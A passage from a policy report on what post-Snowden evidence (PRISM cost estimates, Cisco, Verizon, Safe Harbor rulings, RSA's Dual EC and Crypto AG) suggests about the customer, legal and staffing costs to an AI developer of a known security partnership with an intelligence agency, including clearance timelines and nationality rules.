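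Forrester, a market research company, estimated that the loss could be as high as $180 billion by 2016. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* starts with Castro's high figure and adds $10 billion for US companies that would avoid US cloud providers in their business abroad. Most of the rest is revenue that providers outside the United States would lose because their customers would realise that other governments spy too. So more than half of the $180 billion is not a forecast of harm to American firms, and the analyst who calculated the figure called it "probably unrealistic". Many people repeated the number without that warning. A year later Gizmodo, summarising New America's *Surveillance Costs* (2014), gave the predicted cost to the cloud industry as $22 billion to $180 billion.

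### What later estimates found

Forrester sharply lowered its estimate after surveying customers. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) put the loss to US vendors at $47 billion over three years. Traditional outsourcing companies bore most of it.

| Estimate | Whose losses it counts | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, low case | US cloud providers, outside the US | 2014–2016 | $21.5 billion |
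| Castro, high case | US cloud providers, outside the US | 2014–2016 | $35 billion |
| Forrester, 2013 | Cloud, hosting and outsourcing providers in all countries | To 2016 | Up to $180 billion |
| Ferrara, 2015 | US cloud and outsourcing vendors, from non-US customers | Three years | $47 billion |
| Ferrara, cloud services and platforms only | US vendors, from non-US customers | 2014–2016 | Just over $0.5 billion |

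The $47 billion is larger than ITIF's forecast only because it includes outsourcing. For cloud services alone, Forrester's later figure is about a fortieth of Castro's low estimate. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, since the Gartner market forecasts that Castro used counted online advertising as a cloud service. Forrester's revision is also an estimate, and much of the period it covered was still ahead when it appeared in 2015. But it is based on what customers said they had done, which is better evidence than their statements in the first weeks of the scandal about what they might do.

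Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reports that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from US partners, while more than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had increased the use of encryption. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the key can stay with an American provider, because the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption would protect an AI developer's customers less, since a model normally has to process their text unencrypted.

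American cloud providers meanwhile grew quickly. Amazon reported that revenue at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. The disclosures may still have done harm, because the business might have grown faster without them. But in Castro's high case, US providers' revenue abroad barely rises, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016. Amazon's figures are worldwide and cover only one company, but they make such slow growth abroad seem unlikely.

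By contrast, ITIF's June 2015 report, *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*, put the losses higher. Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote that they would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, and extended the claim from cloud computing to the whole technology industry. They gave no new total, and Castro told Fortune (2015) that ITIF could not cap the figure because the losses had no end in sight. They instead listed companies that had lost business, to support their argument for limits on surveillance.

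### Companies that said they lost business

Cisco, which makes network equipment, is the most prominent company on ITIF's list. In the quarter ending 26 October 2013, its orders fell 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia from a year earlier. Castro and McQuinn say reports of NSA back doors in Cisco's equipment interrupted its sales in those three countries. They also quote John Chambers, then the chief executive, calling the NSA revelations a factor in China.

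However, in Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), Chambers called the disclosures' effect on the company's emerging markets as a whole "fairly nominal" and blamed slowing economies and slower decisions. Orders fell by 18% in India and Mexico, the same as in China. Even in the United States, orders from telephone and internet companies fell by 10%, as Cisco was changing its product lines and giving up unprofitable sales of television set-top boxes. Rob Lloyd, who ran development and sales, said the NSA affair had no material impact but was making customers stop and rethink.

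The dates don't fit ITIF's explanation either. Der Spiegel published its catalogue of NSA back doors for Cisco and other manufacturers at the end of December 2013, two months after the quarter ended, so customers could not have been reacting to that report, though they may already have distrusted American equipment. Frank Calderoni, Cisco's finance chief, said it was hard to separate political causes from economic ones, according to BIIA. Some of the fall in China is probably due to the disclosures, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

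The German government's decision to drop Verizon is much easier to attribute to the disclosures, because the government gave its reasons. Verizon had supplied part of the network linking ministries in Berlin and Bonn since 2010. In June 2014 the interior ministry said Deutsche Telekom would take over, citing the ties between foreign intelligence agencies and companies that the NSA affair had revealed. The ministry's spokesman added that Verizon appeared to be "legally required to provide certain things to the NSA", according to Help Net Security's *Germany cancels Verizon’s government contract due to spying fears*. He called this one of the reasons, so it may not have been decisive by itself.

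Verizon replied that the US government could not compel it to produce data stored abroad, and that it had received no such demand in 2013, but it still lost the contract. Many headlines called this a cancellation, though DW's *Germany dumps Verizon* (2014) says the government would let the contract run out in 2015. Customers that cannot leave at once may still leave at renewal. The contract's value was not available at the time, according to Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row*, and Deutsche Telekom already carried the government's most sensitive traffic.

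Other examples on ITIF's list vary in quality:

- **ServInt**, a web host in Virginia, saw international customers fall from 60% of its business to nearly 30%. This is a large loss, but the company is small and the figures are its own.
- **Birst**, which sells business software, had to work through a European partner because customers there did not want their data in North America. It kept the market and had to share the proceeds.
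- **Salesforce** lost a German insurance company as a customer. Castro and McQuinn also cite its $124 million loss in a quarter after the leak, but its revenue grew by more than a third in that quarter and it had just paid about $2.5 billion for another company, ExactTarget.
- **Boeing** lost a Brazilian fighter-jet contract to Sweden's Saab in December 2013. Anger at NSA may have contributed, but Brazil's government publicly cited price, performance and the transfer of technology.
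- **American suppliers in China** dropped off the government's list of approved products. The list included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none in 2014. But China was already promoting its own manufacturers, and the United States had shut out the Chinese company Huawei.

European rivals used the disclosures in their marketing. Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, said its revenue rose 45% in the month after the first reports. F-Secure, a Finnish company that promised never to share customers' data with governments, signed up more than a million users for its storage service in nine months. Neither figure shows how many of those customers had left an American company, or how many paid.

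### Share prices and users' habits

Investors had reason to estimate the damage as soon as each story appeared. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, examined 27 disclosures about listed companies between June 2013 and March 2014. For each company they used the previous 150 trading days to work out how its shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated the abnormal return, the part of the price change that the market did not explain:

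abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it follows the market.

From the day before each disclosure through the day itself, the firms' shares lost an average of 0.52% more than market movements explained. By the following day, the cumulative loss had shrunk to 0.40% and was no longer statistically significant. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.52% loss is about $500 million, which is within the range of an ordinary day's trading.

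Even this small effect is uncertain. Eighteen of the 27 disclosures fell on just four days, so they are not fully independent tests, and other news on those days could have moved several of the shares together. The sample also mixes companies under legal orders with others that intelligence agencies had hacked, such as Belgacom in Belgium, so it can't show whether investors reacted worse to cooperation than to being hacked. Sinanaj and colleagues suggest that the companies' denials helped the prices recover. They didn't measure effects over months or years.

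Users changed what they searched for and read online, though not necessarily which companies they used. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after June 2013 in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. They found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months and found that visits dropped abruptly after the disclosures, then kept declining.

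Both studies compare periods before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. Neither shows that people left Google or Wikipedia. But a company that makes money from what people type earns less from a user who stops typing sensitive questions, and the number of accounts would not reflect that loss.

### Costs that did not appear as lost sales

Technology firms spent money to keep existing customers. After the MUSCULAR report, Google and Yahoo extended encryption to the traffic between their data centres, and Microsoft announced a similar programme in December 2013. Cisco took extra precautions to stop the NSA from tampering with its equipment and passed the cost on to customers, according to Castro and McQuinn. eWeek reported that companies had also become better at telling users about government requests and publishing the number of requests.

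None of these companies published what the work cost. Some of it was useful anyway, because encrypted links also keep out criminals and foreign spies. The companies would have needed many of those links eventually, but the disclosures made them do the work sooner.

Firms' decisions to build data centres abroad are harder to attribute to the disclosures. Castro and McQuinn report that Amazon began holding data in Germany to play down fears of spying, and that Apple and Salesforce also built abroad to reassure regulators and privacy campaigners. Russia passed a law in 2014 that required internet companies to store data locally. But cloud companies also build near their customers to make their services faster, and Castro and McQuinn argue that some governments wanted the jobs and used surveillance as a justification.

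Few customers seem to have wanted the most elaborate protection. Microsoft opened a separate German cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customer data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018 and closed it in 2021. France invested €150 million in two domestic providers, Cloudwatt and Numergy. The telecommunications company Orange took over Cloudwatt and shut it down in 2020.

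The legal consequences lasted longer. European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that protect it less well, and thousands of companies relied on an agreement called Safe Harbor to send data to the United States. According to Privacy International's *Technology giants implicated in PRISM surveillance system*, the disclosures inspired Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, to challenge the agreement. He complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook in June 2013.

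In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down the decision approving Safe Harbor, objecting that US authorities could get broad access to Europeans' data and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy. The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. It found that surveillance under Section 702 and a related executive order went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans still could not take their complaints to a proper court.

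After each judgment, companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers or stop them. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send users' data to the United States after the second judgment. Meta said it would appeal. The fine was the largest visible cost, more than twice Forrester's estimate of all the lost cloud spending, and it came almost ten years after the first PRISM report. A third agreement took effect in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

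These costs are more clearly linked to the disclosures than most of the lost sales are, because Schrems's complaint relied on the disclosures. But the court based its judgments on US law, not any company's conduct, so even a company that had never received an NSA order lost its legal basis for data transfers along with Facebook.

### RSA and Crypto AG

Two other companies more closely resemble a developer that chooses to work with an agency. Both sold security products, and journalists reported that each company's partnership had weakened its product.

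RSA sold encryption software to other companies. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess, and RSA's BSAFE software produced them by default with a method called Dual EC, which NSA had promoted and which became part of a US standard in 2006. Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it holds a secret number, s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce its next secret. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

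d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret, so they can predict everything the generator produces from then on. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that whoever had chosen the points could know d.

In September 2013, after newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that NSA had undermined an encryption standard, RSA advised its customers to stop using Dual EC, a random number generator. In December, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the contract, that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. RSA said it had adopted Dual EC in 2004, when NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had later relied on the government's standards body. It did not say whether NSA had paid it.

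Several speakers, including Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure, withdrew from RSA's annual conference in February 2014, but the event went ahead. The boycott shows that RSA lost standing among security experts, but it gives little evidence about sales. The share-price study does not show the effect on sales either, because it includes the September warning about RSA but not the December report of the payment.

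Dual EC put Juniper Networks' customers at risk as well as RSA's. In 2015, Juniper discovered that intruders had altered the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the algorithm's point Q with one of their own, which could have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies rigged its machines to let them read the messages of more than 100 countries. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

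Customers suspected the company long before there was proof. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. After his release he spoke publicly about his doubts, and several governments suspended or cancelled contracts. Iran soon started buying again, according to the CIA history that the journalists obtained, and the company stayed in business for another quarter of a century.

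A Swedish entrepreneur bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018. When reports later proved Crypto AG's ties to intelligence agencies, the business said it had known nothing about them. The Swiss government still suspended its export licences, and in 2020 the company announced that it would dismiss most of its staff.

A developer that accepts threat briefings is more like RSA than like Crypto AG, an extreme case in which secret owners ran the company to deceive its customers. RSA said it had trusted NSA's advice on security, and it had to defend itself when that advice looked like sabotage. A developer that takes NSA's advice on protecting its weights could have to defend itself in the same way, even if the advice was good.

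### What a partnership would add

Germany objected to Verizon's legal obligations, and the European court objected to US surveillance law. Refusing the NSA's help would not have resolved either objection. An American AI developer is in the same position, so some of the distrust it might blame on security help would exist anyway. Anything that makes customers think an agency can see their data or has changed the product adds to that distrust.

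The harm also spread well beyond the companies that had dealt with the NSA. A developer that turns down an intelligence agency's security help could still lose foreign customers because a rival accepted it, which weakens the commercial case for refusing alone. The developer could try to set itself apart, as F-Secure did, but an American company would find it harder to keep a promise of independence.

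Measured sales losses were far smaller than the 2013 forecasts, but the full effects of the disclosures took years to appear. The first projects were cancelled within weeks, Germany let Verizon's contract expire after two years, and court rulings came after two years and again after seven. An AI developer whose sales did not fall in the first year after it announced a partnership would still know little about whether its largest customers would renew their contracts or how courts might later rule.

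## What a known agency partnership could cost an AI developer in customers and users

If its partnership with an intelligence agency became known, an AI developer could lose more customers than cloud companies did after 2013, because its users tell it more and can leave more easily. It could also lose fewer, because most of the obvious alternatives work with the US government too. Almost all the direct evidence comes from military contracts, and it covers the first few days of consumer reaction much better than the following months.

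### Why AI customers might react more strongly

People describe their illnesses, debts and marriages to chatbots. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's defence ministry, argues that every exchange with a chatbot reveals the user's preferences and vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). A user often sets out in one conversation what an analyst would have to piece together from many emails, though an email account may hold just as many secrets. Under terms it announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if they let it train models on them.

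Businesses send AI models their contracts, source code and customer records. A dispute over data storage shows how much they care about confidentiality, although it didn't involve an intelligence agency. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep everything customers sent to its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to spot cyberattacks. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers complained, and OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention, meaning it keeps no copy.

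Anthropic changed course within three months. On 1 September it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until a new system was ready (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). It designed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care and law. The first version, released on 23 November, lets eligible customers keep the data on their own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). Software scans the stored data for signs of an attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations.

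Those customers objected to a copy held by a company they had chosen to trust, so they would presumably object at least as strongly to one that an intelligence agency might see. But the new system also makes a red-team test less risky for them, because government testers who break into Anthropic's network can't find conversations that Anthropic doesn't store. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing a method that would hide customers' text from the company even while its model processes it.

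AI customers can also switch suppliers more easily than cloud customers could in 2013, when switching meant moving files and often rewriting software. A business that reaches a model through its own software may only have to change a few lines of code and check that its instructions still work. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Those customers can spend less without cancelling anything. Anthropic also made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, where a customer can change models and keep the same cloud provider.

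Switching gets harder as a customer builds more of its work around one developer. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers that had brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year used both its platform for programmers and one of its applications. The share was around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

### Why they might react less

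A customer that leaves because of an agency partnership has to find a supplier without one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025. Switching to a Chinese model would exchange one government's influence for another's, and France's Mistral works with the French armed forces. A company can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, since no developer then sees its data. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the company has to pay for the computers and the staff to run them.

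Many customers already assume that the US government can obtain their data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. A French customer that knows this and still buys American services would learn little from hearing that its supplier receives threat briefings.

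Some customers might welcome the partnership, since many of the defences that protect model weights from theft also protect customers' data. A bank that worries about Chinese hackers might prefer a developer whose network the NSA has tested. This is plausible, but no sales figures support it.

### The reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

The best measurements of consumer reaction come from the weekend after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday 27 February 2026. The deal came just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use, and would effectively replace Anthropic's models with OpenAI's in classified environments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, published figures in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The table shows the day-to-day changes in its US figures.

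| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Deletions changed far more than downloads or daily users. On Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times Friday's rate. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily deletions averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's US app store a month earlier, reached first place that weekend.

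These percentages make the loss look larger than it probably was. Lee doesn't give the number of deletions. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day (an invented figure), four days at triple the usual rate would remove an extra 0.8% of users. Some of those users may have kept their accounts and used the website. Downloads had jumped on Friday before they fell, so Sunday's figure was only about 6% below Thursday's. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

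The people who switched don't seem to have compared the companies' government ties closely. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract since the previous July and had refused particular uses of its models rather than all military work. Google held a similar contract, yet US downloads of its Gemini app also rose that weekend. A developer's reputation with consumers may therefore depend more on whether it is in the news than on how much it shares with the government.

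OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Having to reopen a signed agreement with a powerful customer within days was a setback for OpenAI, even if most of the users came back.

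### How long the effect lasted

Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when deletions were still rising, so they can't show how long people stayed away. Anthropic's later revenue gives a rough check, since it should have been one of the main beneficiaries if customers had kept leaving OpenAI over the Pentagon deal. Its revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Financial Express.

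The boycott probably explains little of that growth. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, and most of the rest came from customers paying by use. Growth then slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in that quarter, and points to some unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and the data retention rule. None of these involves the Pentagon. By the summer, customers seem to have been choosing mainly on model quality and the terms for their data.

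This is evidence against a large and lasting boycott of OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss of customers, because a company growing this fast can lose thousands of them and still report record sales.

### European governments and American suppliers

European public bodies have been moving some work away from American suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software in October 2025. Denmark's digital ministry announced in the summer of 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would stop using Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 and switch to a French video-call system.

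These decisions are weak evidence about AI developers and intelligence agencies. The governments were replacing office software, and they also wanted to save money, support European suppliers and avoid depending on companies that the US government could order to stop serving them. The International Criminal Court decided to leave Microsoft after the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor. Distrust of American surveillance is part of the background, as it was when Germany dropped Verizon, but is hard to separate from the other motives.

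Some of the same governments have meanwhile moved closer to an American AI developer. In July 2026, four months after its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI reported cyber partnerships that include France, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A government can replace a video-call program with a European one that works about as well, but it has few substitutes for a frontier model that finds software flaws. It can also use such a model without giving it citizens' records. European buyers might therefore accept an AI developer's ties to intelligence agencies where they need its best models, but cite those ties as a reason to choose another supplier for routine office work.

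### How much revenue is exposed

Anthropic earns far more from customers who might dislike an agency partnership than from the government. In a draft of its share prospectus, it said that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Slightly more than a third of its sales in 2025 came from outside the United States. Nearly 80% of consumer use came from abroad in September 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

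Suppose a partnership cost Anthropic a tenth of its foreign revenue. No one has measured such a loss, and the figure is only an illustration. The company would lose between 3% and 4% of its total revenue, several times what it earns from government agencies. But at its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would make up the loss in eight or nine days, and the loss would barely show in its accounts. The same loss would be much more noticeable at a slow-growing developer.

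Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public, on 26 October. Its warnings about public perception mostly concern a bad relationship with the government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the warning that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. These are lawyers' warnings about what might happen, and the company has good reason to list every risk, but they suggest that some business customers dislike a supplier in conflict with Washington, even if consumers reward it. Refusing all security help might therefore worry a developer's American corporate users, even if it reassured its foreign ones.

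### Military use and security help

Users left ChatGPT over what the military might do with OpenAI's models. The public argument was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which have little to do with an agency testing the security of a developer's network. Someone who objects to AI in warfare may not object to stopping Chinese spies from stealing a developer's models. Security help should therefore provoke a milder reaction than the Pentagon agreement did.

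An intelligence partnership could provoke a stronger reaction over privacy than a military contract would. A military customer sends its own questions to a model and doesn't normally see other people's, but a red team that breaks into the developer's network might be able to. The developer can say publicly that the testers will leave user data alone, but can't easily prove it. Briefings and tearlines should cause much less concern.

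The closest thing to a public test came in June 2024, when OpenAI appointed Nakasone, the former head of NSA, to its board and its safety and security committee, partly to help protect its systems. Edward Snowden publicly called the appointment a betrayal, but ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users that August to 400 million in February 2025. Some people may have left, and the appointment didn't give NSA access to anything. Still, the growth suggests that most consumers will overlook a security tie if it doesn't come with a dispute about weapons or surveillance.

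Business customers' reactions are harder to judge because they may say nothing in public and then ask for different terms when they renew. The retention dispute suggests that they would first ask which data the agency could access, and a developer with a good answer might keep nearly all of them.

### Whether to keep a partnership secret

A developer could try to avoid losing customers by keeping the partnership secret. This saves money if the secret holds, and it also protects the work, because foreign hackers would want to know when a test takes place and what it found. But if the partnership is exposed, customers will wonder what else the company has hidden. If exposure would do twice as much damage as an announcement, secrecy reduces the expected loss only when the chance of exposure is below one half, ignoring the benefit of delaying the loss.

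Keeping a partnership secret for years is difficult. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of military contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies had announced the deals in general terms, but the details took 14 months to come out, and many pages are still heavily redacted.

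The papers show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and military intelligence. All four contracts contain a clause on two-way information sharing between the company and the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the extent of the collaboration seemed to be explicit for the first time. The contracts are only indirect evidence about security help, but a customer who reads about the clause will ask what the company sent, and redactions make that hard for the company to answer.

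Journalists could win fewer records of an NSA partnership in court, because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold information about its activities, but that law didn't stop the leaks of 2013. The developer's employees would also know about the partnership, and some might object strongly enough to reveal it. A company that sells shares must also tell investors about anything important to its business. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's founders wrote in the prospectus that the company already works with governments on "cybersecurity, and intelligence collection". The shares still traded above their offer price in the first days after the sale, so investors evidently weren't very worried by it.

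As a middle course, a developer could publish the partnership's terms, naming the agency, the kind of help it provides, and what it may not see or keep, without revealing when tests take place or which weaknesses they find. The developer would do better to publish before anyone complains. OpenAI released its explanations and amendments in March 2026, when people were already deleting the app, and published fuller principles four months later.

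Transparency reports can give customers only limited reassurance about these partnerships. Companies use them to publish how many government demands for user data they received, and US law lets a company that has received national security orders give the number only within broad bands, such as 0 to 99. The reports also leave out voluntary cooperation. A developer could truthfully report very few demands in a year when an NSA red team spent months inside its network. To reassure customers, a report would need a separate entry for security help from agencies, listing the number of tests and whether the testers reached any user data. Customers would still have to trust the developer's account unless an outside auditor with a security clearance could check it against the agency's records.

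## Clearances, nationality rules and their effect on staff

Even if customers accept a partnership with an intelligence agency, it may cause difficulties for the developer's staff. The agency can give its most detailed warnings only to people with a security clearance, and many AI researchers can't get one because they aren't US citizens.

### From a secret warning to a spending decision

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign state can break into a remote-support program that an AI developer uses. To attend the briefing, an employee needs a clearance at the right level, a signed secrecy agreement and a work-related need to know the information. The head of security may qualify even if the chief executive doesn't. If the warning could reveal how the NSA got its information, everyone at the briefing has to meet in a specially protected room and leave their phones outside. Google already handles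 classified data, as Mitch and colleagues note, but a newer developer's staff might have to travel to a government office for the briefing.

Agencies can grant clearances faster in an emergency. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances and brought them to its field offices for a classified video conference about attacks on their banks' websites. The executives still couldn't repeat what they had heard when they returned to work.

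The head of security now wants to remove the remote-support program by Friday, which will disrupt the company for a week. The finance chief, who has no clearance, asks why. The head of security can't answer or safely hint at the reason, because revealing classified information to an uncleared colleague can be a crime. The removal may also reveal the secret, since engineers told to delete one program on short notice will guess that something is wrong with it.

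A developer can prepare for security measures whose reasons are secret by getting a clearance for someone who controls the budget, or by giving the head of security an emergency fund to spend without explanation. Often the head of security can also find a public reason for the same measure, such as an old government advisory about remote-support software. This reason is less convincing than the secret one, but colleagues can check it.

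The other solution is a tearline, a version of the intelligence that uncleared colleagues may read. Mitch and colleagues divide intelligence by its audience, which suggests when to use a tearline and when to rely on clearances. Strategic assessments are for executives, managers and analysts, so a few clearances may be enough. Technical warnings, such as a list of hostile internet addresses, are for the whole security team. Such a list is almost useless if only one person may read it, so it should go in a tearline.

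### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most applicants for federal clearances. In the agency's latest figures, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, company employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance. The Top Secret process takes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to reach a decision. For a Secret clearance, the decision takes 117 days.

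Other official figures look much better, mostly because they measure something else.

| What the figure covers | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, company employees, all cases | Latest in 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole process, company employees, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole process, across government | October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
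| Investigation only, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days |

The second row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so the rise to 243 days doesn't prove that the process has slowed. The government-wide averages in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* come from official reports and include many military recruits, whose cases bring the average down. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that this makes the averages a poor guide for contractors, and an AI developer's staff would be in much the same position.

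The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives the investigation times in the last row. They show progress, since Top Secret investigations previously took 157 days. But they exclude the time taken to decide whether to grant a clearance, which is now the longest stage for company employees. All these numbers may be somewhat inaccurate, because GAO, the audit office of Congress, has found errors in how agencies calculate them.

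Mitch and colleagues warn that vetting AI staff could add to DCSA's backlog of pending investigations, which rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. A thousand AI engineers would add less than 1% to that total, so the delay matters more to developers than to DCSA.

A developer can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone who already has a clearance. The council reports that transferring a vetted person within the Defense Department takes up to two days. Transfers from other agencies may take longer, but former intelligence officers, whom developers have been hiring anyway, are likely to be cleared faster than engineers who have never applied.

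### The citizenship rule and its exceptions

Under an executive order from 1995, only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. Naturalised citizens qualify, and dual citizens can too, but permanent residents do not, even after decades in the country.

The order lets an agency give a foreign national limited access to classified information for a particular project if the agency has a compelling reason and the person has special expertise. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only what the United States would release to their own country.

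This exception would rarely help an AI developer. The rules for company employees allow such access only up to the Secret level and exclude intelligence. A Canadian engineer might therefore get permission to work on a classified engineering project, but not to read an intelligence report on Chinese hackers.

Britain relies more on residence. Its Security Check, roughly comparable to a US Secret clearance, normally requires about five years in the country, though some posts may be open only to British nationals. That could matter to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a British clearance doesn't automatically give anyone access to American intelligence.

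### Duties that last for life

The standard US secrecy agreement binds its signers for life. Someone who leaves a developer after six months still can't discuss a classified briefing they attended there. If they are unsure whether a fact is secret, they must ask before revealing it.

People who see intelligence that could expose its sources sign a stricter agreement. Before they publish any writing that draws on such intelligence, including fiction, they must submit it for review, and the agency has up to 30 working days to reply. Courts enforce these agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim in that case that the book revealed secrets.

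The burden on staff depends on their jobs. A machine-learning researcher who has attended one briefing on phishing can publish a paper on training methods without asking anyone. But a security engineer who has read secret reports on the theft of AI models would have to be careful with a paper on preventing that theft, and a six-week review could make the engineer miss a conference deadline. Developers can limit the problem by sending security managers to briefings instead of researchers, though the researchers would then have to accept more of the security team's advice without seeing the evidence for it.

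Until their clearance ends, employees must report foreign travel and close contacts abroad and undergo continuous checks against government databases. According to ClearanceJobs, about 984,000 company employees are in this system. Company representatives complained that unresolved alerts can stop people from moving to new projects, and that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has no deadline for resolving them.

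### How many researchers come from abroad

Frontier developers don't normally publish their employees' citizenship, so the best evidence is indirect. The most recent large count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors whose papers were accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting for AI research. It defines origin as the country of a researcher's first degree, and by that measure 57% came from China and 13% from the United States. At the time of the count, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

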